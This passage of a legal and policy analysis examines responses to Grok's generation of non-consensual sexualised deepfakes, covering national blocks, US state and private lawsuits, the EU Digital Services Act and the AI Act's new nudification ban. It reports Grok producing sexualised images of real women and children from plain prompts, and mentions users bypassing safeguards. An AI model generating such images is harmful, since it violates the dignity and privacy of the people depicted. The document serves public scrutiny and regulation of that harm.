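The blocks gave xAI an immediate reason to negotiate, and the Philippines obtained a specific promise within five days. It is much less clear whether they made Grok safer. In late January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, Reuters reporters were still getting sexualised images for most of their prompts. X had promised restrictions that depended on local law, so Grok might have behaved differently in those two countries. A block also prevents harmless uses of Grok and does nothing about images already circulating.

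Japan took a softer approach. Its government summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January to ask for improvements and handed over written questions. A week later, it had received no answer. Officials said they might issue guidance under Japan's AI Promotion Act, which has no explicit penalties.

### State and city action in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general sent xAI a non-binding letter calling on it to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes. The first state lawsuits came ten months later.

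On 24 March, the city of Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX under its consumer protection ordinance. The city is seeking civil penalties and a court order to remedy the violations in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026).

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits against SpaceX on 23 November. They were the first by US states over the images, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Both rely on state consumer protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). The states claim that the company knowingly released Grok without obvious safeguards and misled people about how safe Grok and X were. The Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, says the company gave users "false reassurances that their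 data and images would be safe".

The claim about misleading the public might be easier to prove, because a court can compare the company's statements with what Grok did. One such statement could be X's announcement of 14 January, since journalists were still getting sexualised images from Grok in the following days. But a ruling on that claim alone might only require SpaceX to describe Grok more accurately, while the safeguards claim is more directly about stopping the images.

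SpaceX replied that the users responsible had deliberately violated its terms and worked aggressively to bypass its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). That may be true of some users, but it poorly describes the January surge, when AI Forensics found that plain, direct prompts were enough.

Since 1 August, a Minnesota law aimed specifically at the technology has banned apps and websites that let people generate non-consensual sexualised images, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. The maximum fine is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the US Justice Department supported the company. Some free speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota,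 also thought parts of the wording went too far.

In an order reported on 4 September, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's "nudification" ban while the case continues. He said the state had targeted the tools because it had concluded that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms strongly favoured the state. He left the free speech question for later, so the law could still be struck down.

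Frank's order also cites totals that match the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates. The ruling does not seem to depend on the uncertain figure for children, because xAI did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing such images.

### Private lawsuits

Most of the private suits focus on xAI's own conduct. One likely reason is Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. A claim that Grok is a defective product is about something xAI made, so it is harder for the company to argue that it merely hosts other people's content. Whether Section 230 covers an AI system's output is still contested.

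Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She had said that users made sexualised images from her photos, including one of her as a child. On 23 January a woman filed a proposed class action as Jane Doe in federal court in California. Its claims include design defect, negligence and public nuisance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

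The plaintiffs in the class action also cite X's first restriction, which limited image generation to paying users, as evidence against xAI. They allege that by doing this, xAI chose to exploit the victims for "additional commercial profit", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*. xAI could answer that the paywall sharply cut the number of images, but it kept selling access to a feature it knew people were abusing, which is awkward for the company.

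xAI has lost at least two procedural rulings in this case. On 30 July the judge allowed the women suing to keep using pseudonyms, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported. This matters beyond the one case, since victims may be reluctant to sue if doing so links their real names to the images. In late September the judge also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether Grok was defective.

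Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI on 16 March, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge. They want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such material. In the UK, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information over fake sexualised images of her.

In a suit reported in August, an abuse victim accuses xAI of training its model on images of her abuse (Jonniaux, 2026, *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok*). If she can prove this, better filters on Grok's output would not be a full remedy, because the problem would be in the model itself. It could be hard to prove without access to xAI's training data.

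xAI has gone to court against a user as well. In July it sued someone whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported. The suit fits the company's position that users are to blame, but a case of deliberate circumvention says little about the people who simply asked for a bikini picture in January and got one.

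The table compares how quickly each tool took effect, whom it targets and what it has achieved.

| Tool | Speed | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online safety law, UK | Investigation within a week of first contact | X | Open and narrowed to illegal content; no provisional notice by 2 December |
| Data protection law, UK and Ireland | Investigations opened in February | X and xAI in the UK; X in Ireland | No reported decision |
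| Privacy law, Canada | Finding on 11 June | Grok's image generation | Breach found |
| Criminal law, France | Added to an existing case on 2 January; search a month later | X, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino | With investigating judges since May |
| Criminal law, Ireland | 200 reports under investigation by 14 January | Mainly individual images; also Grok | 244 investigations by 3 March |
| Blocking, Southeast Asia | Within days | Grok | Lifted after 5 to 22 days, in two countries after new safety measures or promises |
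| Consumer protection suits, US | Baltimore in March; two states in November | X, xAI and SpaceX | Pending |
| Nudification ban, Minnesota | In force since 1 August | Services that offer nudification, including xAI's | xAI failed to suspend it; free speech challenge continues |
| Private suits | First filed on 15 January | Mainly xAI | Class action continues in California after procedural defeats for xAI |

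## Is platform law enough when the platform's own AI makes the images?

EU lawmakers built the DSA around content that users upload. Under its hosting rules, a platform is generally not liable for a user's illegal picture until it learns of the picture, and must then act quickly to remove it. Grok's public replies don't fit this model well, because the user only asks for the picture and the company's own software makes and posts it. X could argue that the user "provided" the picture by asking for it. That argument seems weak, but the question is unsettled. UK law largely avoids the problem by treating AI output that people share on a platform as user content, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

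The DSA's risk duties depend less on who makes the content, because they cover the design of the service and its related systems. So the law applies to Grok on X. People disagree about whether it goes far enough and takes effect early enough, or whether the AI's maker needs duties of its own.

### The case for enforcing the DSA first

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. For a forthcoming study, she examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it in its yearly risk reports. None of X's three reports assessed Grok.

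The reports also covered child protection narrowly, mostly discussing age checks and minors' access to the platform. One called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", on the grounds that X had the risk under control. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Vergnolle's argument about scope is convincing for the @Grok account and the Grok features inside X. It would be odd if a platform's risk assessment could leave out a tool that posts in its public threads. The reports' omissions are weaker evidence about the December 2025 photo-editing feature, because the third report probably predates it. She also treats the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children as a count of CSAM, but her legal argument doesn't depend on that.

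The reports also show a weakness in relying on the DSA, because the platform makes the first assessment of its own risks. If X leaves Grok out, the Commission has to notice the omission and prove that Grok should have been included. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use this case to define what counts as a related system. A definition would help with future chatbots, but a platform could still include the right system and assess its risks badly.

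TikTok's 2025 report discussed the risk of showing people too much similar content, but it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported its rating of the remaining risk with figures on removed videos. The relevant safeguard deals with videos that TikTok allows, so those figures couldn't show whether it worked. The Commission provisionally found the assessment inadequate in November 2026. It can therefore challenge a poor self-assessment, but in this case people were already using the feed before it did.

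*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case against relying on the current rules. It argues that EU law acts only after the harm is done, depends on victims to find and report the images, and places its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. It also notes that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the US and UK now require removal within 48 hours.

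The first criticism is slightly too strong, because the DSA requires platforms to assess risks before launching a critical feature. But in practice, X launched the feature, the harm followed within days, and the Commission is still investigating.

Their data support the point about small sites. They searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and found 50 "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were live on a site. For many of the others, the search found things like a page linking their name to a nudification app. Better enforcement against X would do little about the sites they searched.

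### How the scandal produced a ban

In mid-January 2026, MEPs called for a ban on nudification tools under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems. They cited Grok's images, and the Commission said it was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). Nudification apps had already been spreading for years, but Grok brought them far more public attention.

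Lawmakers added the ban to a bill already under way, the "AI omnibus", which was mainly meant to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its obligations. A Council of the EU paper from early March records that Ireland backed the addition but urged careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), and approved the final law in June. The ban has applied since 2 December.

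Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the bill with the Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari, said that victims could previously seek a remedy only after discovering an image. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The Grok case supports him, because the EU agreed on a new prohibition and began applying it before the Commission had issued even preliminary findings under the DSA.

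### What the ban prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. Posting a holiday photo on X is therefore not consent to a nude version of it. Consent must also come from the person pictured, so a user ticking a box on their behalf is not enough.

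A company that supplies an AI system breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material. This covers dedicated nudification apps.
- The system has another purpose, but such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Grok would fall under the second. After January, xAI can hardly call the outcome unforeseeable, so a case would depend on its safeguards. These must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or that people report. The recitals, which explain the law, list options such as refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art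 and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

This means that one successful workaround doesn't prove a breach, and that competitors' products are relevant evidence. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the prompts that Reuters tried on Grok in January, which suggests that Grok was well below the state of the art then. But those prompts didn't ask for full nudity, and *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) notes that people can get around OpenAI's and Google's blocks too.

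Surprisingly, given its origin, **the ban would not cover a typical bikini picture of an adult from January** unless the picture showed sexually explicit activity. The recitals limit "intimate parts" to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and they exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal any of these. Transparent clothing would be a harder case. The CSAM prohibition may not cover every bikini picture of a child either, because it uses the definition in a 2011 directive, which centres on sexually explicit conduct and on depictions of sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. The DSA is broader because it requires X to assess effects on dignity, privacy and gender-based violence even where a single picture isn't clearly illegal.

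The AI Act's ban probably doesn't reach most individual users. It prohibits a "deployer" from using a system to make the banned material, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo would mainly face national criminal law.

### Who enforces the ban, and with what penalties

National authorities are the main enforcers for most small apps, but the Commission's AI Office is the main enforcer for Grok, contrary to what news reports often say. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for AI systems integrated into a very large online platform, which covers Grok on X. It is also responsible, with some exceptions, where the same company or group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, which should cover standalone Grok.

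The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The DSA maximum is 6% of turnover. The AI Office can also demand access to a system, accept binding commitments and order a company to withdraw a system from the market. Like the Commission under the DSA, it must issue preliminary findings before deciding against a company, so a case under the ban won't necessarily be quick.

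Under the new law's recitals, the DSA's risk assessment and audits are "the first point of entry" for AI built into a very large platform, though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. In X's case, the new law therefore relies partly on a self-assessment that failed to mention Grok.

Under the recitals, authorities may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. They must also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so X probably wouldn't be fined 6% and then another 7% for the same failure.

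The ban doesn't cover the January surge, because it didn't apply then. An AI Office case would need evidence of what Grok did from 2 December onwards. The DSA is still the Commission's main tool for acting on the surge.

Companies also have to comply before the Commission has finished explaining the rules. It is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version could clarify which safeguards count as "reasonable and adequate", although only the EU courts can give a binding interpretation. The AI Office's procedural rules were also still in draft in October, as Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) reported.

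### Will the ban block lawful images?

Digital rights groups accept that the harm is severe but worry about the ban's side effects. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and others, argues that the ban's concepts of intimacy and sexual content may be too broad. The groups fear that companies will filter too much, affecting consenting adults, sex workers, sexual health information and security research. They also object that lawmakers rushed the ban through as part of an unrelated bill, although the AI Act has its own procedure for adding prohibitions.

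The final text addresses some of these concerns by exempting cartoonish depictions, pictures of people who aren't identifiable, and edits that don't increase exposure or change the sexual activity shown. The recitals also protect medical uses and virtual try-on apps that don't expose intimate parts. EDRi's concern that a company could be liable just because somebody jailbreaks its system seems overstated, because liability requires that the material be foreseeable and reproducible and that the safeguards be inadequate.

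Over-blocking is still likely for nude edits of real people. A general chatbot usually can't tell whether the person in a photo has consented, so the simplest way to comply is to refuse all such edits. That would also stop adults from using the chatbot to edit their own nude photos. This restriction on lawful expression is fairly small compared with the harm in January, and specialised services could still offer such edits if they verified consent.

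Open-source models raise a different problem, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch, which also signed the EDRi paper, warned against making the original developers liable for every misuse. Koever reports that the new rules treat a deliberately modified model as a new system and hold the person who modified it responsible. This seems fair to developers, but that person may be anonymous and hard to find.

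### Will anyone enforce it?

The ban's early results against dedicated nudification sites are poor. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an audit with Benjamin Shultz that found nine of the ten most popular sites still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). The one site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law.

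The researchers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight of the ten removed clothing, and six undressed her completely for free. The only safeguard they found was a checkbox for users to confirm that they had consent. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) quotes Shultz as saying the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition". The pictures may not have been illegal, because the woman wasn't real, but the checkbox wouldn't have protected a real woman.

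A first-day audit shows that the sites hadn't complied voluntarily, but it can't establish whether authorities will act against them in the coming months. In late November, 81 MEPs raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Germany is better prepared because its Federal Network Agency has taken on enforcement and received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties.

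Small sites may also have little to fear from the AI Act's maximum fine. The Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, so a site with annual turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. Collecting even that from an anonymous offshore operator would be difficult.

It may be more effective to cut these sites off from the larger companies they depend on. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. It had already asked Apple's and Google's app stores about such apps under the DSA in October 2025. Shultz and colleagues would go further and give payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars duties of their own.

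These doubts apply much less to Grok. It has a known owner with substantial business in the EU, and the AI Office doesn't have to wait for a national authority to exist. If the ban fails against Grok, it will more likely be because of slow procedure, political pressure or a dispute over what counts as an adequate safeguard.

### Four images under both laws

To compare the laws, suppose that after 2 December 2026 someone makes a realistic nude image of an identifiable adult without her consent. That person may also have committed a crime under national law in each case.

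| How the image was made | Duties under the DSA | Duties under the AI Act ban | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok posts it publicly on X | X must assess and reduce the risk, before launch if the feature is critical and at least yearly, and must deal with the image when someone reports it | xAI must have adequate safeguards for as long as it offers Grok; the AI Office enforces | Whether X can claim a host's protection from liability |
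| Grok makes it privately inside X | X's risk duties probably apply, but there is no public post to remove | Same as above | Whether private images count towards systemic risk |
| Standalone Grok makes it privately | Probably none for X | Same as above | Whether standalone Grok is a "related system" of X |
| Another app makes it and a user posts it on X | X must deal with the image when someone reports it, and must reduce the risk of such uploads | The app's maker is responsible, usually under a national authority; X has no duty | Whether anyone can enforce the ban against the maker |

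The two laws overlap most on the public reply. The victim first needs the picture taken down, and neither a risk investigation nor the ban is designed for that. Prabhat Agarwal, a Commission official, said the fastest tool was a removal order from a national authority under Article 9 of the DSA, which platforms can carry out "within hours" (quoted in IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*).

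It is less certain that the DSA covers images that a user makes inside X and keeps private. The risk of spreading illegal content is a poor fit if nobody else sees the picture. The Commission could rely on the separate risk to fundamental rights, because making the picture can violate the dignity and privacy of the woman shown even if the user never shares it. But it would have to show that the problem was systemic, and private images are much harder for outsiders to count. The AI Act ban applies whether or not anyone publishes the picture.

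The ban adds most for standalone Grok. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system. This could be read to include the website and app, but that is harder to argue than for the features inside X, and the Commission's case concerns Grok's deployment on X. Ofcom ran into a similar limit in the UK. Under the ban, the AI Office can examine xAI's safeguards directly, without first proving any connection to X.

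When the image comes from another app, X is hosting something that a user uploaded, which is the situation the DSA was written for. If X removes the picture promptly and has reasonable measures against such uploads, it has probably done what the DSA requires, even though the app remains online and can make another copy. Only action against the app's maker, or against the companies that keep the app in business, would stop that.
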